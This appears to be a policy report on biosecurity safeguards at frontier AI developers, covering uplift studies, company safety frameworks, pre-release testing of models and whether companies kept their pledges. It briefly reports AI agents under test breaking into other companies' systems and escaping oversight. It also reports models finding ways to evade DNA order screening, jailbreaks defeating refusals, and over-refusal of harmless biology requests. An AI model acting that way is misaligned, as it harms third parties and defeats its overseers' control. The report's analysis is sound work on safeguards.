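# Voluntary Commitments and Legal Mandates for Biosecurity Safeguards at Frontier AI Developers

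## Biological misuse of AI and the forms a rule can take

Biological misuse is the deliberate use of biology to cause harm, for example by making and releasing a toxin or a pathogen (a microbe or virus that causes disease). Governments worried about it for decades before AI became a concern. The worry has grown because the most capable AI models can explain laboratory methods, plan experiments and work out why they failed, which helps both vaccine researchers and people planning an attack. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are giving new actors abilities once confined to state weapons programmes.

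Frontier AI developers, the companies that train these models, responded with safeguards, or measures that lower the risk of misuse. These were entirely voluntary at first, but some governments have since written parts of the practice into law. There has been a similar but less publicized argument about companies that make DNA to order, because a person who wants to build a pathogen may need to buy DNA.

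Specialists distinguish biosecurity, which deals with deliberate misuse, from biosafety, which deals with accidents such as errors and leaks. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy non-profit GovAI, points out that the two overlap in practice. Keeping track of a laboratory's dangerous materials, for example, makes both theft and accidents less likely. But work on AI and biology has so far concentrated on misuse.

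### From intention to harm

*Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) divides the path to deliberate harm into a planning phase and a physical phase. In the planning phase, a person chooses an aim, gathers information and writes a protocol, and may also design or alter a biological agent on a computer. The physical phase starts with acquiring materials, continues through laboratory work and production, and ends with release, after which the agent may spread by itself. In real projects, people often return to planning because experiments fail.

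An AI developer can act whenever someone consults its model. This happens mostly during planning, but also during laboratory work, since someone whose experiment has failed can describe it and ask what went wrong. A DNA supplier can act only when an order arrives. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) treats DNA synthesis as the natural place for a safeguard because it turns a digital sequence into a molecule. Neither company can do much about the decision to attack or the release, which fall to police, intelligence services and public-health agencies. A developer also cannot see what someone does with a downloaded open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can copy), and a supplier may never receive the full order from someone with a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA in the user's own laboratory.

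How much it helps to block one step depends on the others. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, put numbers on this for one scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group tries to start an epidemic. The model multiplies six quantities:

- how many people have a relevant background;
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory;
- what share would get past the authorities and other defences;
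- what share would try in a given year;
- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic;
- how many people would then die.

Righetti then supposed that AI lets an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a fairly complex virus, and also helps attackers plan. Without further safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%. The 90% range around the second figure is 0.15% to 13%, so the absolute numbers are very uncertain. The low end of that range equals the central estimate without AI, but this doesn't mean AI might add no risk, because the two estimates share most of their inputs. A panel of six subject experts and five experienced forecasters gave somewhat lower estimates, with the chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

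Because the factors are multiplied, a safeguard that halves any one of them halves the expected harm, wherever on the path it sits. But the factors may change together. Righetti's scenario already includes AI help in getting past existing defences such as DNA screening, so a weak rule for AI developers can make a DNA supplier's job harder.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available tools, usually a search engine. An alarming answer provides little uplift if the same information is in a library textbook. Uplift may be large when a model gives a beginner an unremarkable answer that saves three months of failed experiments.

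To measure how much a model helps people, researchers give one group the model and another only the internet, and set both the same task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, explains that researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless procedures that require similar skills. A high score on a biology exam is weaker evidence. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, the best model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists working in their own specialities. This shows that the model has knowledge, but not what a novice could do with it in a laboratory.

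Chan and colleagues cite two early studies, an OpenAI trial with 100 participants and an exercise by the research institute RAND, neither of which found a statistically significant advantage for AI over the internet. Later results depend heavily on the kind of task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone on work done entirely at a computer. The paper reports that the models' safeguards "failed to meaningfully impede" them. In a randomised trial of laboratory work with 153 participants, however, access to AI did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete tasks, though they got a little further through them.

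That last result supports only limited conclusions. The trial used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best. In August 2026, SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* described frontier models as increasingly useful across the wider workflow, including laboratory troubleshooting. The trial also studied novices, whereas skilled groups may gain less in relative terms and still become more dangerous, because they already have the equipment and people to use what they learn.

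### General-purpose models and biological AI models

Everything above concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, which work in ordinary language. Biological AI models are more specialised. They are trained on DNA or protein sequences, and drug designers use them daily to predict what a sequence does or to propose a new one.

For a regulator, the important difference between general-purpose and biological models is their input. A general-purpose model receives a request in words, which often reveal what the person wants, and it can decline. A biological model receives a sequence, or a description of a structure, and returns another. Such models "represent no notion of intent", as Chan and colleagues put it, so refusal training cannot work on them. Control has to come from the choice of training data, limits on who may use the model, and checks on what it produces.

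Those limits are often missing. A 2025 survey by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, two policy research groups, examined 57 leading biological tools. It rated 23% of them (about 13 tools) as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of that group (about eight) were fully open source. Another survey, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, examined 375 biological tools and found that only 3% had any safeguards.

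The two kinds of model are also being combined. An AI agent, a general-purpose model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, can operate a biological model for a user who could not. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, distinguishes two resulting dangers. Agents may lower the barriers to entry, so that more people can use existing capabilities. They may also raise the ceiling of harm, so that people who are already skilled can make something more harmful. Testing either model alone can miss both dangers.

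### The main safeguards

Some safeguards change the model itself. Data filtering removes hazardous material from the training data, though the same material is often useful for vaccine research, and later training can restore part of what was removed. Refusal training uses examples and feedback to teach a model to decline dangerous requests, but carefully worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, sometimes defeat it.

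Other safeguards operate outside the model. Classifiers are separate programs that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones, though they also block some innocent questions from biologists. Account monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations. User vetting checks who users are, and trusted access then gives approved users, such as biologists, a model with fewer restrictions. Securing the model's parameters, or weights, protects all the other safeguards, because someone who steals the weights can remove those safeguards.

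DNA order screening happens outside the AI company. Suppliers compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), all its member firms' published policies mention refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs, while data filtering and staged release appear in only some. The usual advice is to combine several imperfect safeguards that fail for different reasons. This is reasonable, but someone still has to test whether the safeguards do fail for different reasons.

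### From private practice to approval before release

A company may adopt any of these safeguards voluntarily or because a statute requires it, and several arrangements fall between the two. The table lists them all from least to most binding.

| Form | Who writes it | Who checks it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private practice | The company | Its own staff | Nothing; outsiders may never hear of it |
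| Public pledge | Companies, often with a government as host | Journalists and researchers | Reputation, and possibly a lawsuit over misleading statements |
| Published policy | The company | Its own staff, and anyone who compares the text with the conduct | As for a pledge, with more text to hold against the company |
| Government guidance | A public agency | Usually nobody | Nothing directly |
| Funding condition | The agency that pays | The agency and the recipient's own institution | The money |
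| Duty to disclose | A legislature | A regulator or attorney general | A penalty for silence or false statements |
| Duty to meet a standard | A legislature, with a regulator filling in detail | A regulator | Fines or orders to put things right |
| Approval before release | A legislature, with a regulator filling in detail | A regulator, in advance | No lawful release, and penalties for going ahead anyway |

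The best-known pledge is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. TIME attributed it to a mixture of genuine concern and fear of legal liability. That fear has some basis. In November 2026 the California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI after AI agents under test broke into another company's systems. The case concerns cybersecurity and its allegations are so far unproven, but the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies partly on a general unfair-competition statute. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during such tests, then ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. If that argument succeeds, developers could face penalties for breaking public safety promises even without a law specific to AI.

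Biology has clearer examples of the middle rows of the table because it has had more time to develop them. The US manual on laboratory biosafety is guidance that federal health agencies write and laboratories follow, but it has no regulatory force. Funding conditions are stronger. In July 2026 the US government barred federal support for defined kinds of dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger traits. However, Batalis notes that most US research oversight depends on federal funding and so does not cover privately funded work. The main exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires anyone in the United States who holds, uses or transfers listed pathogens and toxins to register, regardless of who funds the work. This program is probably the closest American biology comes to the bottom row of the table.

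The EU's AI Act requires AI developers to meet a standard, though a loose one. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate biological risk, and following a voluntary code is one way to comply. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that this leaves companies considerable discretion over how they evaluate the risk and what they report.

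A more binding rule is not necessarily more effective. A funding condition may influence a laboratory that depends on grants more than a fine influences a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

The rows of the table are also less separate than they look. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, in the words of the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The company still decides most of what it promises in the framework. But the California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists failure to comply with one's own framework among the grounds for a civil penalty, and the law firm Steptoe puts the maximum at $1 million per violation. A commitment that a company first made voluntarily can therefore now support a case by the state's Attorney General. The commitment is still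 only partly enforceable, because the company wrote the text and can revise it. Lawyers will probably advise their clients to promise less.

Labels such as "voluntary" and "mandatory" therefore settle rather little. Five questions do more to take an arrangement apart:

1. What triggers it? The answer might be a test result, a model's size, a customer's order or an incident. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, argues that AI biosecurity needs clear triggers for action before a crisis comes, as well as voluntary safeguards.
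2. Whom does it bind? A pledge binds its signatories and a funding condition binds grantees. A statute binds whoever falls inside its definitions, which may leave out small developers, foreign ones or those who give their models away.
3. What does it demand? Publishing a document is much easier than keeping a safeguard at a given strength, and one law may ask for both.
4. Who verifies? In September 2026 Chan and colleagues still listed the lack of any binding verification regime, for DNA synthesis or for access to models, as the gap on the regulators' side.
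5. What follows a breach? It can be nothing at all, a bad week in the press, a lost grant, a fine, or an order to keep the model off the market.

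## How company pledges turn test results into safeguards

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised that their own staff and outside experts would test new models for dangerous abilities before release, including the ability to help with biological weapons. They also promised to protect model weights, publish reports on what their models could do, and share information about risks with each other and with governments. The commitments covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and the companies meant them to last until regulation on the same subjects took effect.

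The text set no level of model ability above which a company had to do more than test and report. A company could find that its model helped people make weapons, report this, and release the model anyway without clearly breaking its word. Anthropic addressed this gap in September 2023 with the first frontier safety policy, a document in which a developer states in advance which model abilities would concern it and which safeguards it would then apply.

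Other companies promised to do the same in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen signed at first and four joined later. Each promised to set and publish its own thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and not to develop or release a model whose risk it could not bring below them. By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the non-profit that first proposed such policies. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and nine gave conditions for halting a release.

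### The biological thresholds

A policy first describes an ability that would call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The upper threshold concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists.

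OpenAI's framework also has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI last revised it in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and was still applying it in September 2026. The table shows these levels alongside three other policies. The Google DeepMind and Meta entries follow the wording that METR recorded in December 2025.

| Company and version | Biological threshold | What the company must then do |
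|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Lower: significant help for people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Upper: a substitute for scarce experts in producing a novel weapon | Lower: keep its "ASL-3" protections or better, including classifiers, vetting of exempted users, jailbreak testing and security for weights. Upper: protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |
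| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High: meaningful help for a novice to create a known threat. Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can do all the engineering without human intervention | High: no release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and security during development. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | Help for actors with low to medium resources that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Security for weights and safeguards on use, with conditions for halting release or development |
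| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) | The model would "uniquely enable" a listed scenario, from less skilled groups making known weapons to well-resourced groups developing new ones | Stop development if the company cannot mitigate the risk; lower grades apply to models that give partial help |
| xAI, June 2026 | No numerical biological threshold; the company judges whether the risk is "acceptable", with a safety margin | No release unless the risk is acceptable; refusal training, standing instructions to the model and filters, "as appropriate" |

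Most of these rows describe help for people who lack skill or money, but they compare that help with different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, uses a world with only the best models of 2023. Suppose a free, downloadable model already gives novices dangerous help, and a company builds another that is equally helpful. The new model would still meet OpenAI's threshold, because the baseline is fixed. Under Meta's wording, the company could argue that its model doesn't *uniquely* enable anything, so Meta's threshold may rise as competitors' models improve.

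The policies also differ on how much of an attack the model must help with. OpenAI's High threshold concerns creating a threat, while Anthropic's lower threshold requires help with both making or obtaining a weapon and using it. A model that was good at laboratory work but poor at the rest could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. None of the companies quantifies "significant" or "meaningful" help, so deciding what counts requires judgment.

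xAI tried a number, but it measured something else. In the framework it issued in December 2025, xAI (2025) would release a model if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test developed with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. This measures how reliably a model refuses, and it has the advantage that anyone with the test could check it. But a model that knows a great deal about pathogens can pass, and someone who asks a hundred such questions could still get four or five answers. The framework that took effect in June 2026 leaves the figure out. There xAI (2026) combines test results with "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

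### From a test to a decision

Before a release, testers need to find out how dangerous the model would be without safeguards and whether the safeguards hold. To measure the danger, they switch off the filters and often use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. To test the safeguards, they need a version close to the one the public will get. If they measure the danger with safeguards on, a capable model can look weak because it declined to answer.

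Outside testers usually have little time to test a model. SecureBio, for example, had access to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with biological filtering off. The model outscored every human expert on SecureBio's knowledge tests. Its results on longer practical tasks were strong but less conclusive.

Companies differ over whether to fix a pass mark beforehand. OpenAI publishes "indicative thresholds", often set near the score of an expert who outperforms about 80% of colleagues. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024, and has since had to make a positive case that a model is far enough from a threshold. Its reasons were that fixed tests might miss new dangers or set off alarms too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These reasons seem fair, given how quickly models outgrow tests, but the change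 also makes the decision harder for an outsider to check, even if the tests are valid.

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who can stop a release run the company that would profit from it. At Anthropic, staff experts write a risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its case is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the decision rests heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose much of the risk anyway. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

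Test results only partly determine which safeguards follow. Anthropic once tied each level of ability to a list of controls. It now describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make, and it separates its own commitments from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For novel weapons, it recommends that the industry have security strong enough to defeat even well-resourced attackers. For itself, it promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, over a wider range of uses. Anthropic's explanation is that if careful companies paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The original policy promised a pause if safeguards were not ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes, but the company has since retreated from that promise.

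### What the companies publish

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It may remove sensitive passages but must disclose that it has done so. At least 200 employees see the complete text. Outside review is required only if important information has been redacted from a report and the report covers a model that can automate much of AI research. Crossing a biological threshold does not trigger this requirement, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at any time.

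When OpenAI releases a major model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safeguards. Such reports are hard to compare across companies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) examined reports from three companies that had all used versions of SecureBio's virology test, and found that the reports gave different details about the test.

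Some companies also publicise results from outside testers. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports how its Grok 4.6 model did on a test from the firm LatchBio that mixes routine biology tasks with 46 tasks that hide a hazard in data files or misleading labels. Grok refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and no other model exceeded 50% on both. Even so, Grok failed to refuse about two in five of the hazardous tasks. This failure rate isn't comparable with xAI's old limit of 1 in 20, because LatchBio designed the hazardous tasks to look innocent.

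### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for the first time. The threshold in force then was similar to today's lower threshold, but it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 crossed this threshold. In one of its trials, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. The company decided that it could no longer rule the threshold out, as it had for every earlier model. The October 2024 rule required Anthropic to show that a model was safely below the threshold, so this uncertainty was enough to require stronger safeguards. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, kept the previous level of safeguards.

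Anthropic had published a plan for the new safeguards seven months earlier, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page. It had four layers:

- access controls, including vetting for partners whose work needed looser limits;
- classifiers that run while the model is writing;
- slower monitoring afterwards, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model;
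- a rapid-response process for finding and fixing jailbreaks.

For the weights, the plan required more than one person to authorise access, and made that access temporary.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protecting the weights against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill and access to steal them. The company argued that the biological danger comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak would lead to this more easily than a theft would. This is plausible, since few employees could steal the weights and most would-be attackers could not run a stolen model. Still, Anthropic changed the standard just before having to meet it, which a company could not have done with a standard set by statute.

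Activating safeguards because of doubt has an advantage when the harm could be very large and better evidence takes months to collect. But it also makes the decision hard to interpret. Outsiders learned that Anthropic was unsure about Opus 4, though they could not conclude from the safeguards alone that the model was dangerous.

### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI warned in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected coming models to reach the High capability level. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its models routinely did. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of four tests for that level. All four concern practical laboratory knowledge, because OpenAI thinks this is one of the main things a novice lacks.

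| Test | Expert benchmark | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that comes from hands-on experience (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The benchmark for the hands-on knowledge test is the score from choosing the experts' most common answer to each question. The other benchmarks are roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra declines some questions that it could answer, so for the last column OpenAI counts every refusal as correct. This deliberately overestimates the score to show the most the model might know. On the hands-on knowledge test, the adjustment raises the number of correct answers from 38 to 54, and Astra passes only because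 of it. Astra fails the test on published protocols with or without the adjustment.

The model passed three of the four tests, but OpenAI says that two of those three may be near saturation, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to tell them apart. It also says that further laboratory trials with people could change its conclusion. Like Anthropic in 2025, OpenAI took the precaution of treating the model as over the threshold.

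OpenAI used different tests for the Critical level, which concerns new threats designed by experts. In these tests, the model had to predict the results of real experiments, such as how a change to a protein affects what it does. Astra missed all four provisional pass marks, though it came fairly close on one, scoring 0.528 against 0.600. OpenAI acknowledges that several of these marks were hard to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It concluded, on incomplete evidence, that Astra did not need Critical safeguards. This was less cautious than its decision on the lower threshold, where it acted on incomplete evidence that the model had crossed. The difference is somewhat reasonable because three of the four results were well short of the pass marks, but the Critical threshold concerns the worse outcome and its tests are newer.

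SecureBio also tested Astra before release, using both a pre-release version and a helpful-only version. Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen, although the scoring excluded refused questions instead of counting them as correct. Its other knowledge scores were level with or lower than those of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra showed clearer gains when working as an agent. When asked to rebuild published biological AI models, it reached 83% of their reported performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

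The results of a test on evading DNA order screening concerned DNA suppliers as much as OpenAI. The helpful-only version scored 0.728, barely above the previous model's 0.726, but it also gave the first answer to earn full marks. SecureBio's experts doubted that answer's efficiency and reliability, so it is unclear whether it would work in practice. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol had raised a similar concern by finding an approach that got past certain screening systems but would have been inconvenient to carry out.

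OpenAI uses several safeguards for Astra, starting with training the model to refuse harmful requests. It can make these refusals stricter for accounts that look risky. In higher-risk settings, a classifier monitors the model's internal activity and pauses the answer if it seems about to become harmful, while a second check determines whether to block it. Two other programs examine every conversation. One detects whether it concerns a sensitive subject, and the other assesses how dangerous the answer is. OpenAI may then restrict or ban a user who keeps seeking harmful answers. Research organisations can apply for trusted access, but OpenAI still monitors their use and prohibits the most dangerous help. OpenAI trained the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that a trick that defeats one is less likely to defeat the other.

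In SecureBio's test, a version of Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered the rest, though not all of those answers are equally dangerous. Astra also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%, an increase that a working biologist would notice. OpenAI hired four outside firms to look for jailbreaks, and none found one that met its criteria for severity.

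The Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on an internal report about these safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI has published a summary of the report but withholds the rest, partly because it could help attackers.

Nineteen days later OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It treated both as High in biology but gave them the safeguards it had designed for the previous generation. When tested without external filters on jailbreak attempts involving high-risk biology, Astra refused 97.3%, Sol 85.8% and Luna 73.8%. All three models were over the same threshold. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards that reduce the risk sufficiently, and the company decides what is sufficient for each model.

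### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum within days of the White House commitments, which included a promise to set up or join a body for sharing safety practices. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum later.

The Frontier Model Forum contributes, among other things, a shared vocabulary. It groups biological safeguards by purpose: limiting what a model can do, shaping how it responds, detecting misuse, controlling access, and helping others defend themselves. It also notes the known weaknesses of each and separates established methods from experimental ones. Without shared terms, if one company uses "monitoring" to mean a filter on single messages and another uses it to mean a search for patterns across months of use, a reader could easily think they offer the same protection.

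The Forum also lets its members exchange information that they would not publish. In March 2025 it announced that all its member firms had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so an early warning can save a competitor from discovering it through an attack. Such exchanges could also raise standards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is much better and would cost no more to adopt. It can act on that promise only if it knows what the rival has done, and it doesn't promise to delay a release in the meantime.

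The Forum cannot make a member do any of this. It has no power to fine a company or block a model, and its members fund it. It describes its list of safeguards as not "intended to be prescriptive" and makes no claim about the best combination. Companies can also adopt its advice and later drop it. xAI's December 2025 framework cited the Forum's testing practices among its reference points, but the June 2026 version cites only standards from other bodies.

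Developers outside the Forum have no obligations to it, which limits what even conscientious members can achieve. The Forum warns that its members' safeguards may become obsolete if other developers release equally capable models without safeguards.

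## Whether companies keep their pledges

The White House commitments of 2023 included no way to check whether companies kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried to check from the outside by scoring all 16 signatories: the seven companies that signed in July 2023, the eight that signed that September, and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

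The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company lets only the staff who need its model weights access them. For each indicator, they searched the company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and awarded a point if they found enough evidence. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team decided the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused many of the disagreements.

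The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. This gap may have more to do with being a large developer than with signing early or being more sincere. Six of the seven July signatories were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, and they took the top six places, while the seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%. Some of the promises also hardly suited the later signatories, because a company that mostly doesn't build models has few weights to protect.

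Security for model weights was the weakest category. Companies averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (One passage in the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but the individual scores fit 17%.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. The next weakest category was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where companies averaged 34.4% and half scored zero.

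Two of the individual indicators bear directly on biology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the dangers the companies had promised to test for, including biological weapons. Only those two showed that they shared non-public information with the US government.

A company can score zero and still have kept its word, because only one of the eight commitments required the companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its weights. A point is also weak evidence, because it shows that a company described a practice, not that the practice works. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Companies that make no audio or images automatically got full marks on watermarking,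 which raised their averages.

The scores also cannot show that the pledge changed anyone's behaviour. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would probably have done this anyway to attract customers. The data end before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, so they are of little use for judging today's safeguards. The study does show that, more than 15 months after most of these companies signed, an outsider reading their own publications could confirm only about half of what they had promised.

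### Promises that changed

A company that finds a pledge too demanding can rewrite it. Anthropic's original 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. The 2024 revision kept a commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. It sets out steps the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risk low, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

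Anthropic was worried about losing ground to less careful companies. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone unless regulators got involved.

The change had little immediate effect on biological safeguards. Anthropic still promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did. But it gave up its promise to stop if a future model could help experts make a novel weapon and it did not yet have adequate safeguards. In that situation, the new policy requires Anthropic to extend protections of roughly the existing strength to more uses.

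Anthropic's policy still includes two narrower promises to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building a "highly capable" model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also wait if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation that most worries Anthropic. For now, the policy defines "highly capable" by how much a model could speed up AI research, so a model could be very dangerous in biology without triggering either promise.

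Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word when it withdrew its promise to pause, according to the writer Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and it published the new text with its reasons. It also pointed out that it had not yet had to choose between pausing and falling behind. But a promise to pause is useful only when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because it thought it would probably face that situation. The critics are right that Anthropic broke its word, even if it followed its own rules for changing the policy.

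OpenAI has given itself a different way out. Since April 2025 its framework has said that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause soon after it appeared. OpenAI attached four conditions:

- it must first confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed;
- it must acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
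- the adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- its safeguards must stay "more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

The duty to tell the public is valuable because it would let outsiders object. But OpenAI decides whether it has met each condition, and the third gets easier to meet as unguarded models from other companies become available, because removing a safeguard from a similar model may then add little to the overall risk.

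In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The *Financial Times* had just reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). It is hard for the public to judge whether a company is keeping its safety promises when the existence of the responsible team is in dispute.

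### The delays of late 2026

Nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it delayed some of its work. Its chief executive announced several voluntary measures on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). News reports tended to treat two of them, a delay in training and a hold on releases, as one.

Anthropic's first measure was to postpone the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model. The company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

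The hold on releases matters more for biological misuse. Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the company as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic also gave outside evaluators, including SecureBio, access to its models similar to what its employees have.

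Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought his group's model slightly underestimated the effect. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

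These two assessments are compatible, since six weeks could matter a great deal for a product launch and very little for the overall pace of AI. Neither measures how well the delay served its purpose, which depends on how much harder the weights are to steal in January than in November and on whether the model is better aligned.

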